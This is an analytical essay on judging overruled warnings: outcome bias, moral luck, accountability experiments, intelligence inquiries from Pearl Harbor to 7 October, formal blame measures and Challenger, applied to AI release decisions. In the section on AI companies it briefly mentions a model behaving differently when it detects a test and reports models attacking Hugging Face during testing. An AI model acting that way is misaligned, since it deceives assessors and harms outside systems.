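Outcome bias affects people even when they know exactly what the odds were. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a doctor went ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy but killed 8% of patients. The average rating was 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. Across seven matched pairs of cases, the average gap was 0.70. The gap might have been larger if the students hadn't rated both versions, since many remembered their earlier answer and repeated it.

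Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, and those seven showed the bias anyway.

Another experiment used bets on a fair roulette wheel. A man who chose a certain $200 over an 80% chance of $300 got an average rating of 15.1, on a scale from −30 to 30, if the bet would have lost, and 9.3 if it would have won. Observers may judge cautious executives the same way, and think worse of a delay if a rival releases a similar model without trouble.

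In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the heart operation case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. The decision's average rating was 1.78 when the operation succeeded and 0.68 when the patient died. In *Looking back on the London Olympics*, Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch treat outcome bias and hindsight bias as independent effects. If they are, correcting one in observers would not correct the other.

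Baron and Hershey allow that when outsiders can't see what a decision-maker knew, a bad outcome is some evidence of a bad decision, especially if the decision-maker has a motive to mislead them. This applies to AI companies that keep their assessors' recommendations private, so a chief executive who wants people to judge the reasoning behind a decision instead of the attack has to show them that reasoning.

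Most participants in the newer experiment also disagreed with the original students' view that the outcome shouldn't count. Only 44 shared that view, and even they gave higher ratings after a success. The others may not have been making a mistake by their own standards, and some philosophers would agree with them.

### Two biologists and one attack

Suppose a biologist at each of two AI companies sends the same warning based on the same evidence, and both chief executives release their models anyway. An attacker uses one of the models, and nobody misuses the other. It isn't obvious whether the biologist whose warning came true deserves more credit.

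Philosophers call such cases moral luck, a phrase Bernard Williams introduced in 1976 and expected to sound like a contradiction. In *Moral Luck*, Nagel uses it for cases where something important about what a person does depends on factors beyond their control, but people still morally judge them for it.

The argument for equal credit starts from the Control Principle, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) calls it, which holds that we can morally judge people only for what depends on factors under their control. It follows that we should not judge two people differently if they differ only in luck. Neither biologist controlled which model the attacker chose, so by this argument they deserve the same credit.

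On the other side, Nagel points out that hardly anybody judges people this way. A driver who neglected to have his brakes checked will blame himself a little if nothing happens, and terribly if he kills a child who runs into the road, though his negligence is the same. In Williams's best-known example, a painter loosely based on Gauguin abandons his family for his art, a choice only success could justify. Nagel thinks the result of such a gamble determines what the person has done.

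Hindsight bias can't explain all of this, because people can work out the verdict for each possible result before they know which one occurred. Nagel imagines a parent who has left a baby in a running bath. While running up the stairs, the parent already knows that leaving the baby will turn out to have been either a terrible act or mere carelessness, depending on what has happened to the baby. But Nagel finds it just as compelling that people should be judged only for what they control, and he thinks nobody has a satisfactory solution to this conflict.

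Even if results matter morally, they matter much more for judging the chief executives than the biologists. One executive released a model that helped injure 30 people, and the other didn't. The philosopher Michael Zimmerman, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, would say that the unlucky executive may be responsible for more without being more blameworthy. But both biologists sent a good memo that an executive overruled. Neither prevented any harm, so the one whose warning came true has no better result to be praised for.

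The attack is still evidence that the warning was based on sound reasoning. Since both biologists reasoned the same way from the same evidence, the attack should raise an observer's trust in both equally. A company that hires the famous one and rejects the other is rewarding luck. But outsiders rarely know that two assessors had the same evidence, and an observer who has seen only the warning that came true can reasonably trust that biologist somewhat more.

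### Should assessors answer for results or for reasoning?

A common recommendation is to ignore results and judge people only on how they reach their conclusions. This would keep assessors from being blamed or credited for luck. Researchers call this approach process accountability, as opposed to outcome accountability, which judges people only on whether they were right.

In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned 1,850 people in a forecasting tournament to be held accountable for their accuracy, their process or both equally. The tournament ran from August 2014 to June 2015, and forecasters could answer up to 137 questions, such as whether the World Health Organization would report a confirmed case of Ebola in an EU country before 1 June 2015. Each question named an event and a deadline, which left little room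 to argue later about whether a forecast had come true.

All three groups had the same training in good forecasting habits, such as looking up how often similar events had happened before. Half of the process score was based on behaviour that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, including how often people updated their forecasts. For the other half, trained forecasters rated the written reasons without seeing the probabilities.

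The researchers averaged each group's forecasts and scored the averages with a version of the Brier score that gives values twice as large as the one used earlier, so answering 50% every time scores 0.5. Lower scores are still better.

| What forecasters answered for | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.28 |
| Both | 0.30 |
| Process | 0.33 |
| Neither | 0.41 |

Forecasters held accountable for their accuracy did better than those held accountable for their process, and the gap grew during the season. Individual forecasters in the two groups were about equally accurate on early questions, but those accountable for accuracy did better on later ones. Chang and colleagues suggest that the accuracy group felt freer to drop standard practices and find out what worked.

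The result for "neither" is less reliable. The researchers recruited that group separately and warn that it wasn't well matched with the others. Its members also received no training or feedback. The lack of training probably didn't cause their poor score, because untrained people who were accountable for outcomes scored 0.27. But the lack of feedback might have, so the experiment can't show how much accountability helped by itself.

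Process accountability did make people better at explaining themselves. When other forecasters read a comment from the process group, they changed their own forecast 10.6% of the time, compared with 9.9% for the group accountable for both process and outcome and 8.2% for the outcome group. Those changes improved accuracy equally often whichever group the comment came from. Persuasion matters for safety teams because an assessor can't prevent harm without convincing a decision-maker.

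The experiment is good evidence against judging assessors by process alone, at least where results are plentiful, but it doesn't support judging them by one disaster. The forecasters in the outcome group got a new score about three times a month, and luck largely evens out over 100 questions. Chang and colleagues say it is an open question whether their findings would hold where people have fewer chances to learn from results. The tournament's forecasts also didn't lead anyone to prevent the events, as a safety team's warnings might.

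A company can hold a safety team accountable for the results of its small, frequent predictions. A warning about a biological attack may never have a result, so the company will usually have to judge the evidence and reasoning behind it. To do that, it would need to know which habits lead to good warnings. Chang and colleagues could learn this from three earlier years of scored forecasts, but most safety teams would have to start by scoring their own small predictions.

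## What did intelligence inquiries conclude when warnings had been given?

Like the newspaper readers who judge the biologist, official inquiries into surprise attacks have to judge a warning after a single disaster. Investigators can usually read the rest of the file and question the people who wrote it, but they have still reached very different verdicts on similar facts, and several of those verdicts haven't lasted.

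### Pearl Harbor

Japanese aircraft attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor in Hawaii on 7 December 1941 and killed about 2,400 people. American codebreakers had been reading Japan's diplomatic messages for more than a year. In October they translated one in which Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to divide the harbour into five areas and report which ships were in each. Naval staff in Washington didn't pass it on to Hawaii. On 27 November they sent Admiral Husband Kimmel, the fleet's commander, a "war warning", but the likely targets it listed were in South-East Asia.

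General Walter Short, who commanded the army in Hawaii, got a separate warning that day. He prepared against sabotage and told Washington so, and nobody there corrected him. On the morning of the attack, radar operators detected a large group of approaching aircraft and told an officer, who assumed they were American bombers due from California.

A commission under the Supreme Court justice Owen Roberts found Kimmel and Short guilty of dereliction of duty after only about five weeks. In 1946 a joint committee of Congress, which had studied the decoded messages in detail, reduced the finding to errors of judgement and also criticised the War and Navy departments in Washington. A Pentagon review in 1995 concluded that others shared the blame, but it didn't clear the two commanders. In 2000 Congress asked the president to restore their highest wartime ranks posthumously, and neither Bill Clinton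 nor George W. Bush did so.

In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), the historian Roberta Wohlstetter tried to explain why so many capable people had missed what later looked obvious. She separated signals, which are evidence of a particular danger, from noise, which is evidence that is irrelevant or points somewhere else. She argued that the Americans had plenty of true signals but had trouble picking them out from the noise. For instance, Tokyo was also asking about ships at Manila, Panama and ports on the American west coast, so its interest in Honolulu hardly stood out, although its division of the harbor into areas was unusual. Much of the noise was good intelligence about other dangers, such as the attacks on the Philippines and Malaya, which Japan launched within hours of Pearl Harbor.

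More than a decade before the first experiments on hindsight bias, Wohlstetter also recognized that a signal becomes clear only after the event, once people know which evidence mattered. Her account makes it hard to blame any one officer for overlooking any one message.

David Kahn, a historian of codebreaking, disputed that the signals were there. He argued in *The Intelligence Failure of Pearl Harbor* (1991) that no intercepted message mentioned an attack on the harbour, because Japan hadn't told its diplomats about the plan. If Kahn is right, better analysts wouldn't have helped much, and the Americans needed better sources, such as decrypted Japanese naval messages.

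### The Yom Kippur War

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973, the Jewish holy day of Yom Kippur. Five days earlier, Lieutenant Benjamin Siman-Tov, an intelligence officer in Israel's Southern Command, had given his superior, Lieutenant Colonel Gedalia, a document describing signs that Egypt was preparing for war. According to Jewish Virtual Library's *The Agranat Commission*, he submitted another on 3 October. Headquarters believed the Egyptian troops were on an exercise, and Gedalia left Siman-Tov's view out of the command's intelligence report.

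Siman-Tov's immediate superior stopped his warning before any decision-maker could overrule it, so it wasn't strictly an overruled warning. Drawing on testimony released decades later, Keinon reported in *Protocols show officer reprimanded for '73 warning* that another intelligence officer was reprimanded for warning that Syria would attack.

The government appointed a commission of inquiry under Shimon Agranat, the president of the Supreme Court. In its interim report, the Agranat Commission (1974) put most of the blame for the mistaken assessment on Eliyahu Zeira, the director of military intelligence, and Arye Shalev, his head of research. Both had held to what Israelis called "the conception", which was that Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. When many warning reports came in, their staff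 explained away the Egyptian build-up as an exercise and the Syrian one as defensive. On 5 October they still gave war a "low probability".

Zeira had also assured the army that he could always warn it early enough to call up the reserves in an orderly way. The commission found no grounds for such an absolute promise, but the army had based its defence plans on it. Zeira gave his warning at about 4:30 on the morning the war began. He expected the attack at 18:00, but it came at 14:00, about nine and a half hours after his warning.

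The commission didn't accept that bad intelligence excused the chief of staff, David Elazar. It found that the data available to him justified recommending a partial call-up at the start of that week, and a large one by the morning of 5 October, even if the enemy's intentions were still unclear. This reasoning follows the cost-loss rule, with an invasion as the loss. The commission recommended that Elazar, Zeira and Shalev lose their posts.

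The commission treated ministers much more gently. The defence minister, Moshe Dayan, had heard the same low estimate as Elazar, and the commission decided that a reasonable minister was not obliged to order more precautions than his generals recommended. It said that a defence minister was not meant to be a "Super Chief of Staff". (The commission did give an opinion on Dayan's direct responsibility, although Jewish Virtual Library states that it gave none on him. It declined only to judge what ministers owed to parliament.) It even praised the prime minister, Golda Meir, for ordering full mobilisation on the morning the war began.

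Many Israelis rejected this division of blame. Public anger over the war and the report forced Meir to resign that same month, and Dayan left office with the rest of the government. The case against Zeira has held up better than the decision to spare the ministers. The Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Revisionist View of the Intelligence Failure of the Yom Kippur War* argues that political leaders themselves made the wrong decision, because they believed even the worst case wouldn't be very bad. People have continued to argue over the facts. In 1994, after a petition to the High Court, the government agreed to open much of the full report, according to the IDF Archives' *The "Agranat Commission" Report*.

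Egypt had massed troops in 1971, in 1972 and in May 1973 without attacking. In his defence, Zeira told the commission that an officer who sees such a build-up for the fourth time takes it for a drill, according to The Times of Israel's *New Yom Kippur War testimony details the failures*. The earlier build-ups were a reason to lower the estimated likelihood of an attack. But the commission thought that the forces in October were unprecedented in size and in how they faced the front, so the earlier build-ups weren't fully comparable.

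The alarm in May had also damaged Elazar's credibility, because he had taken the threat more seriously than Zeira did and no war followed. The American political scientist Richard Betts records in a note to *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that Elazar later complained he could no longer argue effectively with the intelligence officers. Elazar's colleagues had firmly concluded from a single false alarm that Zeira was the better judge, and by October they wrongly trusted him over Elazar. The May alarm may not even have been false, since Egypt might have attacked then if Israel had not prepared.

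### 11 September and the Iraqi weapons

Tetlock and Mellers name the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the missing Iraqi weapons as the two main causes of recrimination against American intelligence in that decade. Critics blamed the agencies for warning too little about the attacks and too much about the weapons.

Hijackers from the terrorist group al-Qaeda killed nearly 3,000 people on 11 September 2001. That January, the White House counterterrorism coordinator, Richard Clarke, had urgently asked for a cabinet-level meeting on al-Qaeda, which took place on 4 September. In July an FBI agent in Phoenix had suggested that the bureau look into extremists who were training at American flight schools, but his memo didn't reach the FBI's senior leaders before the attacks. On 6 August the president's daily intelligence briefing carried the headline "Bin Ladin Determined To Strike in US". Nobody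 had combined these warnings into a forecast of the attacks, and most of that summer's threat reports pointed to targets abroad.

In 2004, the commission that investigated the September 11 attacks found failures of imagination, policy, capabilities and management, but said it did not aim to blame individuals. Congress then created a director of national intelligence to make the intelligence agencies work together. The CIA's inspector general wanted panels to consider whether particular officials should be held accountable for their performance, but the agency's director, Porter Goss, refused in 2005 to convene any. The official account is still mostly accepted, though people disagree about whether the White House had enough warning to do more.

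In October 2002, US intelligence agencies produced a National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq. Most of them judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, was rebuilding its nuclear programme and could have a bomb within the decade. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003 and found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. Investigators later concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

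Accountability ping-pong, with the miss in 2001 causing a false alarm a year later, may partly explain this. Analysts were also reacting to an older miss. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors had found that Iraq was much closer to a bomb than the agencies had thought.

The State Department's small intelligence bureau dissented from the nuclear judgement, writing that the evidence that Iraq was pursuing a comprehensive nuclear weapons programme was not compelling. It doubted that some aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were meant for enriching uranium, and it called reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa "highly dubious". Experts at the Department of Energy agreed about the tubes, but their department still joined the majority in thinking that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme.

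The dissent had very little influence before the war. A public version of the estimate, released the same month, claimed that all intelligence experts agreed Iraq was seeking nuclear weapons. In July 2003 White House officials told reporters that neither President Bush nor his national security adviser had read the whole classified document, which included the State Department's objections.

The State Department's analysts received credit later. In 2004 the Senate's intelligence committee explicitly sided with them, finding that the evidence had not supported the majority's nuclear judgement. The following year Thomas Fingar, who had helped lead their bureau, took charge of analysis for all the agencies.

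The analysts deserved this credit, but only for correctly judging the strength of the nuclear evidence. They had not forecast that inspectors would find nothing, and they largely accepted the claims about chemical and biological weapons. Anyone could have checked their judgement of the nuclear evidence in 2002 by reading the same reports, and it would have been just as sound if soldiers had later found a hidden programme. Of all the warnings and dissents in these cases, theirs comes closest to one that investigators could judge without using the outcome.

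In 2005 a presidential commission found that US intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in nearly all their judgments about Iraq's weapons. It found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' conclusions, but it had no authority to examine how policymakers used the intelligence. A divided Senate Intelligence Committee examined that in 2008 and concluded that officials' statements about a nuclear programme generally matched what the agencies had told them, but did not convey how much the agencies disagreed among themselves.

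Tetlock and Mellers list the standards that the director of national intelligence set for analysts in 2007. Analysts must describe how reliable their sources are, express uncertainty properly, separate evidence from assumptions and include alternative views where appropriate. They must also be accurate, though the standards acknowledge that accuracy is sometimes hard to establish. Tetlock and Mellers regard this as mainly process accountability. They think dissenters also need some accountability for outcomes, because an analyst who takes an unpopular position may suffer for it immediately and needs some assurance of being compensated if it proves correct.

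### 7 October 2023

On 7 October 2023, fighters led by the Palestinian group Hamas crossed from Gaza into Israel, killed around 1,200 people and took about 250 hostages. Israel had obtained a version of the plan for the attack five years earlier.

According to Ynetnews' *'Jericho Wall'*, named after the Israeli term for Hamas's attack plan, intelligence officers found a conceptual version of the plan in 2018, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu learned of it that year. They obtained a detailed version in May 2022. It described a far larger assault than Southern Command's most extreme scenario, which assumed several dozen attackers at six to eight points. Most senior officers thought the plan showed what kind of force Hamas hoped to build, and did not expect Hamas to carry it out soon.

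Only two or three junior non-commissioned officers in military intelligence insisted that Hamas could carry out the plan. One of them, known publicly as V, worked in Unit 8200, which intercepts communications. In late September or early October 2023, V emailed the intelligence director of the division guarding Gaza and other senior intelligence officers, writing that Hamas had forces that had practised the plan and would know what to do when the order came. A lieutenant colonel responded to V's warnings, "It sounds imaginary to me" (Hanauer and Connell, 2024, *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views*).

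V's warning about Gaza was specific, identifying Hamas as the attacker, the method and Hamas's readiness. But the passages that Hanauer and Connell quote give no probability or date, and an inquiry into V's judgement would also need to examine V's other warnings.

Soldiers who watched the border, many of them young women, also reported that Hamas was preparing a large attack. Hamas killed many of these soldiers on 7 October. Hanauer and Connell argue that a rigid hierarchy led officers to stifle dissent, especially from female observers and analysts.

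The plan reached more people than V's interpretation of it did. In July 2022 Yaron Finkelman, then head of the military's Operations Division, ordered preparations for war based on the plan, but Ynetnews reports that no action followed. Herzi Halevi, the chief of staff in October 2023, says nobody had told him the plan existed, although he had earlier headed both military intelligence and Southern Command. Some senior officers who read the 2022 version didn't know about the one from 2018. People familiar with testimony to a later inquiry said commanders might have asked for more troops on the border if they had known how long Hamas had been working on the plan.

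Shortly before the October 7 attack, the military set up red teams to challenge the belief that Hamas was deterred and wanted a long-term arrangement. These teams argue against an official assessment, unlike red teams at AI companies, which attack a model. At the end of September, the military's teams reported that they largely agreed with the belief. Their next report was due in November. Assigning people to challenge an assessment evidently doesn't guarantee that they will find fault with it.

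Israel later learned that Hamas had nearly carried out the plan at least twice in the two years before the attack, around spring holidays. Israeli intelligence agencies hadn't noticed at the time. A forecast of an attack on one of those holidays would have counted as a false alarm, even though the analyst who made it had understood the danger almost perfectly.

In February 2025, the Israeli military published the results of its first inquiries into the Hamas attack, and an official spoke of a "complete failure" (Sasipornkarn, 2025, *Israeli military admits failure to anticipate Hamas attack*). The Center for Israel Education (2025) noted that three of the findings repeated the Agranat Commission's: officers had underestimated the enemy, missed warning signs and left the army unprepared.

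In November 2025, a panel of former senior officers led by retired general Sami Turgeman reported on the quality of 25 of these inquiries after interviewing 80 officials. The panel concluded that the intelligence "could and should have led to an alert" and that the surprise did not come from a lack of information, according to a summary quoted by the news agency JNS. Israel National News reported that the panel found fault at every level from the General Staff to the Gaza Division.

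Later that month Halevi's successor, Eyal Zamir, removed the former heads of intelligence, operations and Southern Command from reserve service, according to Ynetnews' *IDF ousts commanders over Oct. 7*. The former head of Southern Command was Finkelman, whose order to prepare, given about 14 months before the attack, had no effect. The panel had chosen not to blame several officers who shaped policy on Gaza in earlier years but had left their posts by 7 October. Ynetnews' *Between accountability and absurdity* reports criticism that this hides the origins of the failure. The Agranat Commission faced a similar complaint from Shmuel Gonen, the head of Southern Command in 1973. He protested that he had held the job for only a few months and that his predecessor had neglected it.

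None of these inquiries could judge politicians. Zamir wrote that it would be wrong to focus only on the military, and he called for an outside commission like the one after 1973, according to Ynetnews. A separate panel under another retired general, Roni Numa, is examining how officers handled the plan, but its mandate also covers only the military. It was still at work in July 2026, when the Israeli broadcaster Arutz Sheva (2026) reported Numa's first public remarks about it. The State Comptroller (2025), Israel's public auditor, said his own audit would cover political leaders too.

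Hanauer and Connell blame leaders more than analysts. They argue that civilian leaders moved intelligence resources away from Gaza to other threats, and that defence and intelligence leaders refused to question their belief that Hamas was content to govern. They say the Americans failed to piece together the evidence before 11 September, whereas Israeli analysts did so but their leaders would not look at it. Their account seems broadly right about V and the observers, but most of the senior intelligence officers who discussed the plan also misjudged it.

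As of early December 2026, Israel has no state commission of inquiry into the attack. A state commission is the most independent kind under Israeli law. The president of the Supreme Court appoints its members, and it can summon witnesses and make recommendations about individuals. Netanyahu opposed one for three years and proposed a commission appointed by politicians. In September the High Court postponed ruling on petitions for a state commission until after the October election and told the government to report back by 15 January, as Bandel (2026) wrote for the Israeli news site ynet.

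On 25 November Israel's new parliament gave preliminary approval, by 65 votes to 50, to a bill that would set up a state commission of inquiry into the October 7 attack. The Jerusalem Post's *Knesset advances bill to establish state commission of inquiry into Oct. 7* reports that the commission's five members would examine the period from August 2014 to January 2026, which should prevent earlier officials from escaping blame because they had left their posts. The bill must pass three more votes, and the commission would then have a year to produce an interim report, according to The Straits Times' *Israeli lawmakers advance Bill for Oct 7 attack commission inquiry* (2026). On 4 December Netanyahu offered for the first time to accept a state inquiry, as part of a coalition deal and provided both sides agree on the judge who leads it, according to i24NEWS's *Eisenkot aims to form government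 next week as Netanyahu offers state inquiry* (2026).

### Are such failures inevitable?

Betts argued in 1978 that no reorganisation can prevent intelligence failures, because evidence is ambiguous, judgement is ambivalent, and reforms decay after the shock that produced them. He thought the worst failures came mainly from leaders' psychology, since leaders often dismiss correct estimates, and much less from analysts missing the relevant facts.

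Betts considered the usual remedies impractical or harmful in new ways. Worst-case analysis would produce constant alarms. Giving every side an equal hearing strengthens wrong arguments as well as right ones, and a leader who isn't an expert will struggle to choose between experts who disagree. Leaders also lack time. He writes that even as a low-level member of the National Security Council staff, he could never read all the analyses relevant to his work.

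Betts's notes show how inquiries can teach opposite lessons. A Senate committee concluded that American officials had misjudged the Cyprus crisis of 1974 partly because they looked at the latest raw reports instead of finished analyses. In 1973 officials had made the opposite mistake, trusting finished analyses that played down the chance of war and disregarding the raw warnings. Betts also matched each of several reforms proposed for Israeli intelligence after the 1973 war with a body or practice that already existed in the United States, whose agencies had also failed to foresee the war.

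He also repeats a story about a British Foreign Office researcher who served from 1903 to 1950. Each year, worried colleagues predicted war and the researcher denied it. He later said, "I was only wrong twice." He was right about 96% of the time, but he failed to predict either world war.

Critics have replied that Betts gives too little weight to the quality of the warning. In *Intelligence and Strategic Surprises* (1987), Ariel Levite compared Pearl Harbor with the Battle of Midway six months later. By then American codebreakers could read enough of Japan's naval code to forecast the target and approximate date, and Admiral Chester Nimitz used their forecast to ambush the Japanese fleet. Leaders may therefore listen when a warning is precise enough. The comparison isn't quite fair, because by then the United States was at war and its commanders expected to be attacked.

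Erik Dahl's *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013) examined attacks that the authorities stopped as well as ones they missed. Dahl found that general warnings about a growing threat rarely led anyone to act, while specific warnings often worked if leaders were receptive. A researcher who studies only disasters can't discover this, just as nobody can judge a safety team from its misses alone.

Amy Zegart's *Spying Blind* (2007) disputes the claim that organisation matters less than psychology. She counted 23 occasions when the CIA or the FBI might have disrupted the 11 September plot, and blamed the missed chances mostly on structures and habits left over from the Cold War. In many of her examples, one office failed to tell another what it knew, a problem that better rules could plausibly fix.

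Betts is probably right that some failures will always happen, but the improvement in American tornado warnings suggests that their number can be reduced. His claim that the fault usually lies with decision-makers fits the summer of 2001 fairly well. It fits 1973 less well, because the chief assessor was badly wrong. Gedalia, who held back Siman-Tov's reports, and the officer who judged V's warnings imaginary were also intelligence officers. A simple contrast between analysts and leaders leaves out the people between a junior assessor and the final decision-maker, who can do as much damage as either.

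### What carries over to AI companies

Investigators at an AI company could reuse many of the questions from these inquiries. If they were investigating the biological attack that followed the 1 June release, they would ask, with Siman-Tov's case in mind, whether the chief executive saw the biologist's finding of 14 successes in 20 attempts or only a manager's summary of it as "some remaining concerns". Following Wohlstetter, they would read the other warnings that reached the chief executive that week. They would also ask, as the Agranat Commission did about Elazar, whether the chief executive should have taken precautions even on the lowest estimate available.

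Investigators could apply the lesson of the Iraq estimate by checking whether the summary that outsiders saw included any dissent, which is easier if the company has a formal channel for dissent. They could also respond to the criticism of the Turgeman panel by including people who set the testing policy and then left. The terms of past inquiries have often protected the most senior people, and whoever appoints the investigators should take that into account. If a chief executive commissions the inquiry and limits it to the safety team, readers can't conclude anything from the absence of findings about the chief executive.

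AI safety warnings differ from intelligence warnings in two ways. No adversary plans a model's faults, whereas Egypt presented its preparations as an exercise and Hamas deliberately misled Israel about its intentions. And if the biologist's finding seems doubtful, a colleague can run the same test on the same model the next day. Executives therefore have less excuse than generals for leaving an ambiguity unresolved. The contrast is weaker for misuse investigators, who do face people trying to hide. A model that behaves differently when it detects a test could also mislead its assessors.

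The company also controls the release. A chief executive can usually postpone a release while analysts settle a disagreement, whereas Israel could not postpone the wars of 1973 or 2023. The biologist only has to judge whether the model is too dangerous to release as it is, while Kimmel needed to know when and where Japan would strike. Control over the release doesn't remove every danger, since OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during testing, before any release. But it does weaken two of the defences that helped decision-makers in these inquiries. An executive who chose the release date can hardly claim to be surprised by the timing. And the Agranat Commission excused Dayan because he had followed his advisers, a defence that isn't available to an executive who overruled them.

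## How is blame divided between those who warned and those who overruled them?

*Responsibility and Blame* (2004), by the computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern, proposes a measure of blame exact enough to calculate with. Under this measure, the total blame for a disaster isn't fixed, so blaming the chief executive more doesn't necessarily mean blaming the safety team less, though people often talk as if it does.

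### Degrees of responsibility and blame

Chockler and Halpern define a person's degree of responsibility for an outcome as

responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that person. Someone who played no part in causing the outcome has a responsibility of zero.

Suppose three executives vote on a release and two votes are enough to approve it. Each supporter's responsibility is 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other votes that would have to change to make that supporter's vote decisive. If the vote is 3–0, none of them could have stopped the release alone, but each vote would have been decisive if one other executive had voted no. So k is 1 and each executive has a responsibility of 1/2. If the vote is 2–1, either supporter could have stopped the release, so k is 0 and both have a responsibility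 of 1, while the executive who voted no has none. These responsibilities add up to 1.5 after the unanimous vote and 2 after the split one, so proving that one executive was fully responsible doesn't clear another.

Blame also depends on what people believed before they acted. It is a person's expected responsibility, averaged over all the situations they thought possible:

blame = Σ (probability of a situation × responsibility in that situation)

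Chockler and Halpern give the example of a firing squad of ten marksmen. Only one has a live bullet, and none of them knows which one. The marksman who fired it has a responsibility of 1 and the others have none, but each of the ten has a blame of 1/10.

Suppose an executive thinks there is a 10% chance that a new AI agent will leak customers' files, and that postponing the launch would prevent this. If the executive launches anyway, their blame for a leak is 0.1. If a tester's report raises their estimate to 40%, their blame rises to 0.4. If three executives instead approve the launch by a 3–0 vote, each expecting the others to agree, each has half as much blame, so the report raises it from 0.05 to 0.2.

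An observer should judge an executive who left the report unread by what it would have told them, so that executives can't keep their degree of blame low by not reading it. Chockler and Halpern discuss a similar case, in which a doctor gives a patient a fatal drug without knowing its side effects. The doctor has no blame when judged by their own beliefs, but a lawyer could argue that the doctor should have known, because the medical literature described the danger.

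How much a warning should change an executive's estimate of the risk depends on who sends it. If the executive starts at 10%, a warning from Team B, which rarely raised false alarms, should raise the estimate to about 60%. A warning from Team A should raise it to about 35%, and one from somebody who warns about every release should leave it at 10%. Overruling a team with a good record is therefore more blameworthy, and a team that warns indiscriminately gives executives an excuse for ignoring it.

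An executive might also argue that an attacker, not the release, caused the harm. Chockler and Halpern discuss a similar case from the legal scholars H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. Somebody throws a lighted cigarette near a forest, and just as the fire is about to go out, another person deliberately pours oil on it. Hart and Honoré hold that only the person with the oil caused the forest to burn. By Chockler and Halpern's measure, the smoker has a responsibility of 1/2 if the other person wouldn't have started a fire on their own. Their answer fits AI companies better, because a company that tests its models for misuse expects some users to be attackers and can hardly call an attack unforeseeable.

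### The cost of not going ahead

Chockler and Halpern deliberately left people's intentions and alternatives out of their measure of blame. It makes President Truman partly to blame for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but they note that a moral judgement would also have to consider what else he could have done and what would have followed. For release decisions, the most important omission is the harm of not going ahead. The executive who launches the agent has a blame of 0.4 whether postponing the launch would have taken an afternoon or bankrupted the company.

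Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, added this cost. They compare what a person did with each alternative:

blameworthiness = (how much the alternative would cut the chance of harm) × (N − its extra cost) / N

The larger N is, the less the cost counts as an excuse. N must be greater than the cost of the most expensive option, but beyond that the choice is partly subjective. The person's overall blameworthiness is the highest figure for any alternative.

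Suppose postponing the agent would cost $20 million and an observer sets N at $50 million. Launching then has a blameworthiness of 0.4 × 30/50 = 0.24 compared with postponing. Suppose engineers could instead limit which files the agent can open, which would cost $500,000 and cut the chance of a leak from 40% to 10%. Launching without the limits has a blameworthiness of 0.3 × 49.5/50, or about 0.30, compared with launching with them. The executive is more to blame for skipping the limits than for refusing to postpone because the limits cost much less, even though postponing would have reduced the risk more. An executive who launches with the limits in place has a blameworthiness of only 0.06 compared with postponing.

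That figure isn't zero, even though launching with limits may well be the best choice. If a leak would do $40 million of damage, the limits prevent $12 million of expected damage for $500,000. Postponing as well would cost another $19.5 million to prevent another $4 million of expected damage. So a person can be somewhat blameworthy for a harm without having made a bad decision.

Choosing N is also a moral judgment. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner introduce cost with the case of Bob, who could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. Few people would blame Bob for not doing so. A company that would lose a month's revenue by heeding a warning has a much weaker excuse, especially if it keeps that revenue while its customers bear the danger. An observer could reasonably set N high in such cases.

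### The night before the Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the shuttle's booster rockets, had advised NASA not to launch. Rubber seals called O-rings kept hot gas from escaping through the boosters' joints, and the engineers feared that cold rubber would seal too slowly. On the earlier flight with the coldest O-rings, at 53°F (12°C), more soot had got past the seals than on any other. The forecast for launch time was about 26°F (−3°C).

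The Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the Space Shuttle Challenger accident, took testimony from most of those involved. On a conference call, Robert Lund, vice president of engineering at the contractor Thiokol, recommended not launching below 53°F. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, said he was appalled by the recommendation but wouldn't launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights, and that the rule might ground the shuttle until April.

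Thiokol's staff asked for five minutes off the line and took about 30. Roger Boisjoly, a seal specialist, and a colleague kept arguing against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening. A senior vice president then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund and three other managers agreed to recommend launching, and one of them, Joseph Kilminster, read their reasons to NASA and faxed a signed copy.

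Lund later tried to explain why he had changed his mind. Before earlier flights, Thiokol had always had to show NASA that its boosters were ready. That night, he testified, his team felt it had to prove that they weren't, and it couldn't. The evidence was thin and partly contradictory, since soot had also got past a seal on a flight at 75°F. When somebody on the call asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he said he didn't have the data to do it.

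Asking for proof of failure means delaying the launch only when p is close to 100%. Under the cost-loss rule, that would make sense only if a delay were nearly as bad as losing the shuttle and its crew. Boisjoly couldn't calculate the probability of failure, but nobody on the call had shown that it was low.

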